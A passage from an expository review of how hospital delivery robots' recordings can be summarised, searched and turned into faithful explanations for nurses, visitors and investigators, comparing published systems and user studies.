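For object questions answered from the raw video, the log-odds of a correct answer were −0.584, a 36% chance. Query-driven summaries added 0.549 (p = 0.005), raising the chance to 49%. For event questions, they raised it from 51% to 64%. Unprompted summaries made no reliable difference to accuracy (−0.301, p = 0.130). The coefficients therefore attribute the improvement to query-driven summaries, although one sentence in the paper credits the unprompted ones.

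Tasks also took longer with query-driven summaries, at 630 seconds compared with 474 for the raw video. Unprompted summaries saved 29 seconds, but that difference could easily be chance. Some of the extra time with queries was spent waiting for the software, which needed about 9 seconds to make a storyboard, 16 for a short video and 23 for a text summary. At six queries per task, the wait averages 96 seconds, so faster computers could remove much of the extra time.

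A complete recording is of limited use to someone with little time to review it. Control participants had eight minutes to skim the full 40-minute recording, and they answered only about a third of the object questions correctly.

The format made a large difference. These estimates for the query-driven group come from a second regression, which leaves out the control task:

| Format | Object questions right | Event questions right | Time per task |
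|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | 72% | 50% | 10 min 12 s |
| Short video | 51% | 82% | 12 min 17 s |
| Text | 29% | 56% | 8 min 59 s |

The differences between formats may partly result from the study design. Everyone seems to have had the same video and the same six questions for each task, so the storyboard may have come with easier object questions. The comparison with raw video has the same problem. Comparing queries with unprompted summaries is safer because both groups answered the same questions in the same formats. The advantage of queries was larger in that comparison, at 0.945 (p < 0.001), which for object questions with a storyboard is the difference between 50% and 72%.

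### The second barrel and the fallen door

One robot passed two blue barrels, but 16 of the 30 participants answered that there was only one. Those who searched for "blue barrel" often got a short video of the more prominent barrel. The selection step makes this likely because it takes the six highest-scoring clips, even if several show the same object. The unprompted video also showed only the prominent barrel.

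Another question was whether the robot had knocked down a door while trying to get through it. Of the 15 people with an unprompted storyboard, 12 answered "no" or "not sure". One of their 24 pictures showed the fallen door, but not how it fell.

Better selection could have found the barrel. The summary already included the door, but to understand it, people needed to see the few seconds around the fall or a log line showing that the robot was pushing forwards without moving.

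People with unprompted summaries were also significantly less confident in their answers than people with raw video. Some correctly suspected that the summaries left things out. Participants in both groups liked text least, mainly because it gave them no evidence to check.

### When the supervisor does not know what to ask

Participants in the study had questions that told them what to look for, such as a door, but a supervisor in the morning has no such list. Even with the questions, participants found it harder to write queries about events than about objects.

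The 02:10 delivery shows how this could go wrong. The robot spent more than half of its 15-minute trip in front of a parked bed. An unprompted storyboard that skips similar pictures would probably show the bed once, and the supervisor would conclude, correctly, that the bed had caused the delay. But the supervisor would have no reason to ask about the visitor the robot touched. She was behind the robot at the time, so a forward-facing camera could at best have caught her walking away.

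The log is a better place to look for such moments. At 02:14:07 the robot's speed dipped while its command stayed the same, and software can search a whole night of odometry for similar dips. It can then add the pictures from just before and after each dip to the summary.

An operator can also write a standing list of questions for the software to answer about every trip, such as whether the robot touched anything, whether it reversed near a person, and whether anything fell over as it passed. The operator should add a question to the list after every new complaint.

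A long list will produce false alarms, which also added to the supervisor's workload in the underground contest. Sorting the results by how much harm each event could have done would help, and the supervisor could leave the delays until last.

### Questions about a whole day

Newer systems build a searchable memory as the robot works. An early one, *ReMEmbR* (2024), stores written descriptions of short video clips with their times and positions, and a language model searches them to answer questions.

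*Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2025) presents a more structured memory called DAAAM. It divides each camera image into objects and tracks them from frame to frame. It then picks a small set of frames that together show every object clearly, and a model writes a detailed description of each object. When the robot sees an object again, the software merges the sightings but keeps the old descriptions with their times. The result is a map of objects and places with a history, which a language model can search.

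DAAAM was tested on 210 questions about recordings of up to 35.8 minutes from a robot on a university campus. It got 71.1% of the yes/no questions right. Its answers about location were off by 41.75 m on average, and its answers about time by 1.79 minutes.

Later work improved on these results. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) adds a store of surprising moments to DAAAM. The software compares each new piece of video with what came just before and saves the moments that differ most from it, which make up 1.7% of all frames. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps selected frames and lets a coding agent write new tools when the existing ones cannot answer a question. The table compares results on the same 210 questions.

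| Memory system | Model that answers | Yes/no questions right | Average position error | Average time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReMEmbR*, two versions | GPT-5 mini | 43% and 46% | 53 m and 56 m | 2.3 and 4.1 min |
| DAAAM | GPT-5 mini | 71% | 42 m | 1.8 min |
| DAAAM with surprising moments | GPT-5 mini | 80% | 37 m | 1.5 min |
| DAAAM | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 36 m | 2.2 min |
| ReSight with added tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 25 m | 0.5 min |
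| Coding agent with a larger budget | Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 26 m | 0.5 min |

Part of the progress comes from better language models, since a newer one raised DAAAM's score by about ten points. The older system could score below 50% on yes/no questions because more of the right answers are "yes" than "no", and language models tend to answer cautiously. The systems still locate objects poorly. The best on this measure, DAAAM with GPT-5.6 Sol, located only 52% of objects to within 10 m, and even the smallest average error in the table, 25 m, could put a trolley in the wrong ward. An auditor should take the robot's own position from the log and use these systems to find the right pictures.

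Saving surprising moments helped more than saving the same number at random, which scored 76%. But a moment can be important without looking surprising. For example, nothing in front of the robot's camera changed when it backed into the visitor.

Keeping the original pictures also matters, because a written description leaves out whatever its author did not think worth mentioning. In *LVMem*, Khoruzhaya, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) asked three systems the colour of a horse sculpture that a robot had passed. DAAAM had stored that its surface was reflective and the older caption-based system that it was metal, so both inferred that it was silvery. The team's own system went back to the original picture.

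Counting is difficult even when the system has the pictures. Che and colleagues asked their system how many booths like the one in a photo a robot had passed on an office patrol, and it failed in all five attempts. The robot had passed the same booth more than once. With a tool that merged sightings by place and time, the system answered correctly all five times. So a system can undercount by picking only the most obvious barrel, or overcount by treating each visit as a new object. *Learning to Live*, from the robot maker AgiBot, is the closest test so far to a supervisor catching up in the morning on work done while they were away.

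*Learning to Live* (2026) describes a robot that recorded an office building for 24 hours in October 2026. Software reduced the video to 1,296 pictures, about one for every 67 seconds, each linked to written notes. The team asked six questions three times each. One was whether anyone had visited after 02:00, and someone had, briefly, at about 06:56. The system scored 29.5 out of 30 and took 81 seconds per answer. A coding agent with the raw video scored 24 and took 16 minutes. When asked who owned two cups, the system named an owner for one but not the other, because the second cup had been on the table before anyone arrived.

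This is impressive, but the test covered one robot on one day, and the team wrote the questions and scored the answers by hand. The system could name people partly because the team had registered their photos, which a hospital should not do with its visitors.

A memory that grows every day eventually takes too much computation to search, so some systems delete parts of it. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a humanoid robot. It stores the robot's past as a tree, with detailed observations at the bottom and broad summaries at the top. Old entries expire unless a language model judges them relevant, and it learns what is relevant from users' complaints about forgotten details. This cut the memory's size by 45%, but the first time users asked about something, the answers were only about half as good as without forgetting.

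That is a reasonable trade for a household robot whose owner asks about keys every week. But an audit often depends on a question nobody has asked about an event before, so deletion should apply only to the quick-search memory and never to the log. The system leaves a placeholder for each deleted stretch of time. Any summary for a supervisor should do the same, so that the supervisor doesn't mistake a deleted hour for one in which little happened.

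### Checking what a summary left out

Summaries still leave out a lot when the subject matter is demanding. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) assessed AI summaries of 120 video clips. Only 64.2% included every visible legally relevant event, and only 55% were free of factual errors. Newer models are probably better, but *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) found omissions and factual errors in current ones. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that wrote the notes for the AgiBot robot, made factual errors in 67.6% of the captions that left something out and in 41.3% of the rest.

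A second AI model could check the summary, but omissions are harder to find than false statements. A checker can test a statement by finding the matching moment in the recording, but to find an omission it has to go through everything the summary does not mention. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined AI-written clinical notes and found that AI judges were much worse at noticing missing information than at catching false statements. Five types of fix, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not solve the problem. Human review is not a safe fallback either, since doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages in an earlier study that the paper cites caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors.

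In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, two AI judges agreed poorly about which defects human reviewers had missed, and each found the fewest defects in captions from its own family of models. A hospital should therefore not use the same company's models to write and check the summary.

Planting events is a more practical test. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, inserts extra events into videos and counts how many the captions leave out. An operator could do the same on a real route by tipping over a traffic cone beside the robot on ten nights and checking how many of the morning summaries mention it. If only six do, the supervisor knows roughly how far to trust the summaries on fallen objects. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of events, so the operator should vary what they stage.

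A supervisor can also look at random stretches of the recording that the summary skipped. This is a good way to notice common omissions, such as a robot that regularly blocks a fire door, but it is unlikely to catch a one-off accident. An 18-hour day contains 6,480 ten-second stretches. If the supervisor looks at 100 of them, the chance of seeing the one in which the robot touched the visitor is about 1.5%.

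## Turning the record into an explanation, and checking that it is true

Once a supervisor or investigator has found the relevant moment in the log, they will want to know why the robot acted as it did. Software can turn the log into an explanation in several ways. The table shows the explanations that four of these methods might produce for why the 02:10 robot backed up by the lift.

| Method | Possible answer | Where the reason comes from |
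|---|---|---|
| Template filled from the log | "I backed up 0.30 m at 02:14:06, after waiting." | The log gives the order of events but no reason |
| Reading off the behaviour tree | "I had no route. Clearing my costmaps, turning and waiting had not helped, and backing up comes next." | The rules the robot followed |
| Contrastive answer | "I backed up instead of waiting because my five-second wait was over and I still had no route." | The same rules, cut down to what separates the two options |
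| Language model given log entries | "I backed up to let a visitor pass." | The model's guess from entries that are close together in time |

The last answer is a made-up example of an easy mistake. The laser scans show legs moving past the robot four seconds after it began to reverse, so a language model could well connect the two events. But the robot had no rear sensor and could not have detected the visitor. The hospital would be giving her a false explanation, that the robot was being polite when it hit her.

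### Templates and behaviour trees

A template is a prepared sentence with gaps for facts from the log. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, used templates to let people ask the CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon about past trips. The software works out which calculation the person wants (largest, smallest, average or total) and which trips to include. For "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?", it averages the times of all logged escort trips to that room and puts the result into a sentence.

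The software began with no vocabulary and asked the user whenever it met an unfamiliar expression. In a test on 133 questions written by 20 people, it eventually interpreted about five in seven correctly without asking for help. A current language model would handle the wording much better, but it still makes sense to let an ordinary program do the calculation, because if the software misreads the question, the person gets a correct answer to a different question rather than an invented number.

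Unlike a template, a behaviour tree can supply a reason that the log does not contain, because the tree's rules determine what the robot tries next and the log shows which steps failed. This works best for failures that the robot notices. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compare systems that explain a failure afterwards with systems that predict it, and point out that a predicting system can include the information behind its prediction in the explanation. An operator whose robots make such predictions should log those predictions too.

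### "Why this and not that?"

People who ask "why" often have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why the robot took the long corridor usually means "instead of the short one". *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to use the alternative to shorten the answer. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences.

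In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor coffee free from the staff kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own staff card. The full answer to "why?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
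- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program gives only two parts of the full explanation: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The program finds where the two options diverge in the agent's plan and drops everything irrelevant to that choice. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once the full answer had more than ten parts.

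Winikoff also tested the answers on people, analysing 104 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and were given full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. People who got no explanation trusted the machines slightly more than those who got full explanations, although that difference could be due to chance. In two of the six scenarios, they were also significantly more confident that the machine had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

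Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario, the contrastive answer explained why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. This answered the wrong question for anyone who had never thought of tossing it. The software should therefore ask people which alternative they mean. If someone wants to know why the robot backed up at 02:10 instead of turning round, the useful answer is that it had already tried turning.

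An explanation can be short and still not be useful. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people, mostly young academics, about surprising actions by a kitchen robot. In one case, the robot opened the dishwasher before collecting the cups because it could not open the door while holding anything. Explanations that named the deciding circumstance scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for those that listed the robot's current beliefs at length and 1.59 for those that gave only its overall goal. "I was delivering medicine" would be a similarly poor answer to the visitor because it also gives only the goal.

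For an audit, though, ratings of trust and usefulness don't matter if the explanation is false. The machines in Winikoff's study behaved sensibly and their explanations were accurate, but convincing false explanations might have raised trust just as much.

### How the León system answers questions

The recorder from León, whose hash chain protects the log, also has a part that answers questions in ordinary language. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built it in four steps:

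1. A program goes through the recording and turns selected messages into time-stamped text, such as the robot's position, the speeds it ordered, the status of each goal and the behaviour tree's steps. It also looks for detours. If the points on the planned path move further apart and the laser scan suggests an obstruction, it can note that an obstacle changed the route.
2. The system cuts the text into chunks and computes an embedding for each, as the video summaries did for pictures.
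3. When someone asks a question, the system computes an embedding for that too and picks out the chunks that match it best.
4. A language model receives the question together with those chunks and writes the answer.

This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model facts about the particular trip that it could not have learned in training. The León team used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and ran everything on its own computer. A hospital that did the same would not have to send its recordings to an outside company.

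The language model can use only the data that the first three steps keep. The first step keeps the robot's ordered speeds but discards its odometry. On the 02:10 trip, the best evidence of the contact is a dip in the odometry while the ordered speed stayed the same, so even a perfect model could not mention the dip. The hash chain doesn't prevent this omission, because it protects the recording and not what the model writes about it.

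### How often the answers were right

The team tested the system on a robot that had to visit three points in a simulated hospital. The first scenario had no obstacles. In the second, an object blocked the planned route to the second point and the robot went round it. The third added an object that blocked the only door to the first point, so the robot had to give up on that goal. The team asked each of 16 questions six times in each scenario, which gave 288 answers. One question was "Why did the robot re-plan the route?" and another was about the robot's speed on the way to a particular point.

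GPT-4, a stronger language model, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. It marked at least 75% right in each scenario. Answers about route changes scored consistently well. Answers about particular goals and locations scored worse, with just over 50% marked right in the first scenario and about 70% in the second.

In the third scenario, the model sometimes failed to notice that a goal had been cancelled, and it confused steps that had failed with steps that had recovered. When asked the broad question of what had happened during navigation, it got less than 65% right until the team told it to go through the goals in order. These mistakes are a problem for an audit because people are most likely to want an explanation after a failed trip, when the log has the most steps to confuse. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues blame some of the errors on retrieval,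 which could pick the wrong chunk when many chunks mentioned the same goal.

Seventeen people also rated 48 of the answers on whether they were understandable, satisfactory, detailed, complete and useful. Most ratings were high, and when an answer was wrong or vague, the raters tended to disagree instead of all marking it down. They had a description of the task and a map, but the map did not show how fast a robot was going or which step of its behaviour tree failed. A good rating from readers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

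The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, a measure of how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing. People who found an answer satisfactory therefore usually found it useful and complete as well, but the answers could still be wrong. The team compared GPT-4 with the human raters by looking at two charts of average scores. They found similar patterns but did not report a rate of agreement.

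### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

The more recent *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a home-help robot's five parts its own explainer. The parts handle planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. One language model explains planning problems, and another reads the navigation logs using examples of typical failures. Speech needs only a template, because its explainer covers a single fault, running out of time before finishing a sentence. For asking people for help, the team adapted the program that answers "Why A and not B?" for behaviour trees. The pizza explainer ranks the ingredients by how much they influenced the choice.

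A selector decides which explainer should answer. It first checks whether the last plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, and if so it sends the question to the explainer for that part. Otherwise a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

The team staged 20 situations with a real robot in a studio flat, such as putting obstacles in its way or leaving it plugged into its charger. Three versions of each task and three ways of asking gave 180 explanations per method. Three of the researchers scored the explanations against the known causes, without knowing which method had produced each one.

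| | HEXAR | One language model given all the logs | All five explainers, answers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

Extra information made the answers worse. In one test the robot had not moved because it was charging, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave this reason, and the merged version did too, but the merged version also reported a nonexistent fault in the robot's plan. An engineer who believed that report would look for a bug in software that was working properly.

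The comparison probably overstates HEXAR's advantage, because the researchers chose situations that matched its five parts, so an explainer already existed for every fault. The single language model also came close to HEXAR on navigation, which matters most for a delivery robot, and fell behind mainly on the complicated task of asking people for help. All the language models in the test were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Larger current models would probably make fewer mistakes, as they did when answering questions about a robot's video.

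Still, the León and HEXAR results both suggest that a small language model reading a robot's logs without specialised help gets roughly a quarter to a third of its explanations wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a nurse asking about a late delivery, but not for an investigator deciding whether a hospital injured someone.

HEXAR's selector also depends on the robot detecting a failure. When the 02:10 robot touched the visitor, no step of its behaviour tree reported a failure, and backing up worked as designed. No explainer would examine that moment unless someone asked about it.

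### Why a plausible reason is not enough

In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue that explanations of robots that work among people must track how the robot actually decided. They reject accounts constructed afterwards to make the behaviour seem sensible. One of their reasons is that people act on explanations. A robot that drops an object because its gripper slipped needs a different remedy from one that drops it because it wrongly believed somebody had told it to let go. Both robots look the same from outside, so a plausible guess may lead to the wrong repair.

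Their argument also draws on an old example from the philosophy of science. You can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not make the pole that tall. Likewise, a program can find patterns that predict what a robot will do without finding what makes the robot do it.

Arnold and colleagues want an explanation to cover up to three things: what caused the action, what the robot was trying to achieve, and which social rules it was taking into account. An explanation should cite purposes and rules only if the robot's program contains them. A robot that says it was "just trying to help" is manipulating the listener if nothing in its program represents helping.

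A delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped at a dropped kerb to wait for the crossing light, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. The robot had no concept of blocking someone's way. A faithful explanation would have been that it was waiting at the spot marked on its map, which its makers promised to change. A fluent apology about always looking out for pedestrians would have hidden the problem that needed fixing.

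To show that faithful explanations are possible, the researchers built a simulated robot that shops for its owner. It has two rules, to leave the shop with as many items as possible and never to leave with anything it has not paid for. The second rule has the higher priority. The shop sells a watch and a pair of glasses, and the robot can afford only one of them. When someone asks why it did something, the program works through these steps:

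1. If the thing did not happen, it says so.
2. If the robot could not have done anything else, it says that.
3. Otherwise it works out the best alternative and names the rules that the alternative would have broken.

When a person asks the robot why it did not leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the person asks which rule, the robot says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. The answers are faithful because they come from the same rules and comparison the robot used to choose its action.

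Rules of equal priority have weights. The robot prefers breaking one rule k_1 times to breaking another k_2 times if

k_1 × w_1 < k_2 × w_2

where w_1 and w_2 are the weights. Suppose a hospital gives each minute of delay a weight of 1 and each trip through a quiet ward a weight of 5. The robot will accept a four-minute detour to avoid the ward, but not a six-minute one. When a patient complains about the noise, the hospital can point to the number that decided the matter, and the patient can ask who chose it.

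The shop is far simpler than a hospital corridor. Its robot has complete information about its surroundings, nothing happens by chance, and people have to phrase their questions in particular ways. Real robots act on uncertain sensor readings, and Arnold and colleagues leave open how to explain decisions that depend on probabilities.

One objection to this standard is that it would exclude learned controllers, even ones that drive more safely. Arnold and colleagues do not apply it to every machine. They accept that a chess program need not explain its moves, and that a Mars rover may not need to explain itself either, because its engineers understand it well. They also cite the view that a black box should not make decisions that people cannot accept without a direct explanation. A hospital could use a learned model to recognise people and objects, and explicit rules to decide whether the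 robot may reverse. It would then have a faithful explanation of why the robot reversed, which is what people are most likely to ask after an injury.

### When the controller logged no reason

A controller learned end to end is a single model that turns camera pictures directly into motor commands, so its log may contain only the pictures and the commands. Love and colleagues point out that robots whose control software is built from separate parts produce useful intermediate signals, such as the planned path. Without these signals, a language model's explanation of a swerve is a guess based on the same pictures a person could look at.

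An investigator can test the guess that the robot swerved to avoid a trolley by painting the trolley out of the saved pictures and running the controller on them again. If the controller still commands a swerve, the explanation is wrong. Accident investigators use the same kind of causal test, and it largely answers Arnold and colleagues' objection because it examines the controller itself. But if the swerve disappears, the test shows only that the trolley mattered, not why the robot went left instead of stopping. The edited pictures may also change the controller's behaviour simply because they look strange.

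An easier test is to ask about an event that never happened. The programs by Winikoff and by Arnold and colleagues both first check whether the event took place. If a language model gives a fluent reason for a stop that the robot never made, the operator should not rely on its reasons for real stops.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which is why the León team asked each one six times. Love and colleagues set their models to pick the most likely next word every time, so that the answers would repeat. The nurse and the investigator would then get the same answer to the same question, though it could still be false. An operator should also save each question, the log entries that the model received, the model's version and its answer, because the explanation may itself become evidence.

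### Answers that people can check

Perera and Veloso suggest giving people checkable answers, which they define as answers that contain both the result and a way of verifying it. For example, a robot asked about its shortest task would reply that it took 42 seconds, and add that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The listener can check the result by subtracting the first time from the last.

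Another of their examples shows how well this can work, apparently by accident. The robot reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds. But

2,163 ÷ 14 = 154.5

so somebody seems to have swapped two digits. If the robot had given only the average, nobody could have noticed.

Checking the arithmetic shows only that an answer is internally consistent. The times and places are more useful because someone can compare them with records that the robot did not make, such as door logs. Perera and Veloso tested whether the software understood questions, but not whether people checked the answers. Most people probably won't check a routine answer, but a single lawyer or suspicious relative who does could find a mistake.

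Their templates deal with times and distances, but the idea would also work for reasons. The system could require a language model to attach a log entry to each claim, and an ordinary program could confirm that the entry exists and has the right time. For "I backed up because I had no route", the model would attach the behaviour tree entries for the failed moves. For "I backed up to let a visitor pass", it could attach only the scan of the visitor's legs, and the times would show that the robot started reversing four seconds before that scan. This will not catch every false reason, since a model can cite a real entry that does not support its claim, but a person can examine the cited entry.

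### Replaying the action after the objects have gone

It is hard to explain in words what a robot did in a place that has since changed. If a bed stood by the lift overnight and is gone by morning, "a large object at 132 m" means little to a visitor. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a robot that acts out what it did. The software records the commands and projected images for a chosen step of the behaviour tree, then sends them to the robot again with the original timing. A projector on the robot marks where things used to be on the floor or table.

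Replay is especially useful when the robot has not detected its own mistake. The researchers used a robot with an arm that collects gearbox parts. It picked up a scrap of wood that it had misidentified as a part, and it put a part into the wrong section of a container. It had detected neither mistake, so it could not explain them. But a person who sees it reach for the wood again, with a green patch marking what it had identified as a gearbox part, can work out what went wrong.

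Han and Yanco tested this with 665 people, who had to work out where the robot had picked up the wrong object, why it had made the detour and where it had put the part. They compared physical replay, projection and speech, separately and together. All three together worked best overall, but each had its strengths:

- Projection alone was enough for 60% of people to work out the reason for the detour.
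- Speech alone quickly told people which section of the container the robot had used.
- For the wrong object, projection or speech helped more people to a quick answer, but also left more people with no answer at all. Physical replay was slow but accurate.

Han and colleagues call the results on trust and workload inconclusive. In Ngo's (2024) experiment, where a robot explained failures to pick up and place blocks, participants preferred speech to non-verbal explanations such as head and arm movements. Since four in ten people did not understand the detour from projection alone, an operator should add a spoken or written sentence.

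Physically replaying the 02:10 collision would be unwise with anyone standing behind the robot, and it would not settle whether the robot touched the visitor. Han and colleagues found that their robot ended a replayed drive a few centimetres from where it should have been. The 02:10 robot would have stopped just short of the visitor if it had reversed 5 cm less, so an error of that size could determine whether the robot touches her in the replay.

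Projection is safer because the robot can stay still. It could draw its blocked route on the floor by the lift, with the outline of the bed that its scanner recorded. The space behind the robot would stay blank because it had no sensor there, so the visitor could see that it had no information about the spot where she was standing. The projection would not show that the hospital had switched off the automatic stop, so somebody would have to tell her.

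## Which explanation suits which person

An outline of a bed projected on the floor near the lift might help the visitor, but the nurse who was waiting for the 02:10 delivery needs only a sentence or two, and the engineer needs speeds and settings. All these accounts come from the same recording, so somebody has to decide what to include in each one.

### One journey told 36 ways

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, describe a program that varies a robot's account of a journey to suit the listener. It has three settings:

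- Abstraction sets the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, level 2 uses angles, distances and times, level 3 uses only left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and level 4 uses the names of rooms, corridors and landmarks.
- Locality sets how much of the journey the account covers. This can be the whole route, a region such as one floor, or the area around a single landmark.
- Specificity sets the amount of detail. A general picture gives the start, the finish and the total distance or time. A summary gives the same facts for each floor, and a detailed narrative describes every stretch of the route.

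Four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity make 36 possible accounts of one journey. The program takes the three settings, the route and a map with named places, and goes through these steps:

1. It picks the vocabulary for the chosen level of abstraction.
2. It labels the points on the route with information from the map, such as the corridor they lie in.
3. It cuts the route down to the part that the locality setting covers.
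4. It divides that part into segments, one for each phrase it will produce. A general picture has one segment, a summary has one per floor, and a detailed narrative has one for each labelled stretch.
5. It fills in a template for each segment.
6. It joins the phrases together.

In one example, the robot went from a third-floor office to one on the seventh floor. For a researcher who wanted every detail, the program listed in order the starting office, a corridor, the lift, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and the final office. For someone who had walked with the robot and wanted to know how far they had gone on the upper floor, it produced "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

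Rosenthal and her co-authors ran the program on 24 random routes and counted the words in each account. Detailed narratives had 55 to 104 words, summaries 14 to 21, and general pictures 10 to 18. The settings do change the account, but the team did not ask listeners whether the accounts suited them.

For an audit, the program would need to describe the route the robot actually took. In the tests it described planned routes, and a plan made at 02:10 would not have included the parked bed. The program would also need to stop picking at random between verbs such as "visited" and "passed", which it does to avoid repetition. If a box of medicine went missing, it would matter a lot whether the robot had visited a ward or only passed it.

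Suppose the hospital makes both changes, and adds templates for stopping and reversing. The program could then describe the 02:10 trip in these ways:

| Settings | Account |
|---|---|
| Level 4, whole route, general picture | I started from the pharmacy and reached the ward. |
| Level 2, whole route, general picture | I travelled 240 metres in 910 seconds. |
| Level 2, area around the lift, detailed narrative | I turned and waited for 26 seconds, reversed 0.30 metres in 2 seconds, then stood still for 482 seconds. |

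All three accounts are true, but only the last mentions that the robot reversed, and none explains why. The settings control the words, the place and the amount of detail. Rosenthal and colleagues say that developers can add other settings. For an audit, the most useful one would control whether causes are included.

### Alert, info and debug modes

A language model can replace the templates. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, which narrates a home robot's work in one of three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a short summary of what the robot observes, its state and its plan, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode adds all the details, including the numbers.

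RONAR first picks out key events, moments when the camera picture or the robot's joints have changed a lot or when the robot starts a new step of its task. A language model then summarises the surroundings, the robot's internal state and the plan. The summary of the internal state describes the same fact both precisely and in plain words. In one example, the arm is at 54.59% of its maximum height, or about halfway up. Finally, the model turns the summaries into a narration in the chosen mode, using the earlier narration to avoid repetition.

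In the user study, 24 people rated narrations by five systems. RONAR's narrations scored highest overall, at 4.50 out of 5. Those from a language model given all the raw data came second, at 4.13.

The same people then tried to find and explain failures in recordings of a robot putting a cup in a sink. They used four displays: the video alone, the video with graphs of all the sensor readings, the video with key pictures and the robot's current step, and that third display with RONAR's narration. People were significantly faster with the narration than with the video alone. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because the paper calls the narrated display more accurate than the others but later describes its accuracy as similar to that of the video alone. Showing people all the sensor data did not replace an explanation, since adding the graphs made them no more accurate than the video alone.

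The study did not compare the modes with one another. Everyone who had narration got alert and info together, and nobody got debug, so the study provides no evidence for the plausible ideas that engineers do better with debug mode and nurses do better with alerts. Participants also knew that every recording contained a failure, whereas a supervisor checking last night's trips doesn't know whether there was one.

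All three modes depend on the key events. At the setting the RONAR team chose, the system kept about 30 of every 1,018 frames. For 38% of the failures, it kept no frame within 1.5 seconds of the moment things went wrong. Someone who switches from alert to debug gets more detail about the moments RONAR kept, but nothing more about the others.

### When people want an explanation, and what they ask

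Most of the time, people do not want an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Lennart Wachowiak and others showed 186 people 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something. Participants rated possible responses by the robot, such as explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising or asking for help. Explaining why was one of the two best-rated responses in every type of situation except normal operation. The other responses suited far fewer situations.

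Wang and colleagues' earlier study of a kitchen robot also found that people want explanations when something surprises them. On an ordinary night, the nurse would be happy to receive the medicine without a report on how it got there.

In a later study, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask household robots. Participants watched short videos and read lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. A few of the lists included accidents, such as a broken plate.

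The most common questions, at 21%, were about details of the task, such as which objects the robot had used. Only about 10% were why-questions. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. They gave the highest ratings to questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure it was acting correctly. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories.

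The two studies seem to disagree about how much people want to know why, but they made different comparisons. Participants in the 2024 study compared an explanation with an apology or a request for help after a particular event. Participants in the 2025 study rated questions, mostly after watching videos of robots doing chores without trouble. The visitor's situation is more like the robot errors in the 2024 study, so she probably wants to know why.

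The 2025 results are still useful for an audit because they suggest that people care a lot about what will happen next time. The nurse already asked whether to expect another delay, and the visitor may well ask whether the robot could hit someone else tonight. An account of what happened doesn't answer either question, so the hospital must also say what it has changed.

People with less experience of robots asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while more experienced people asked more about how it made decisions and handled difficulties. A hospital should therefore probably begin with the facts when it writes to a visitor. But only four of the 100 participants had programmed a robot, so the study provides little evidence about what a maintenance engineer would ask.

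### The levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE transparency standard turns the question of who needs what into a checklist. According to IEEE (2022), the standard received approval in December 2021, came out the following March and is still active. *IEEE P7001*, the paper on the draft, describes five groups of stakeholders:

- users, who need to understand what the robot does and why, so that they know how far to rely on it
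- the general public and bystanders, who need a basic understanding of the robots around them
- safety certifiers, who need evidence of how the maker checked the robot
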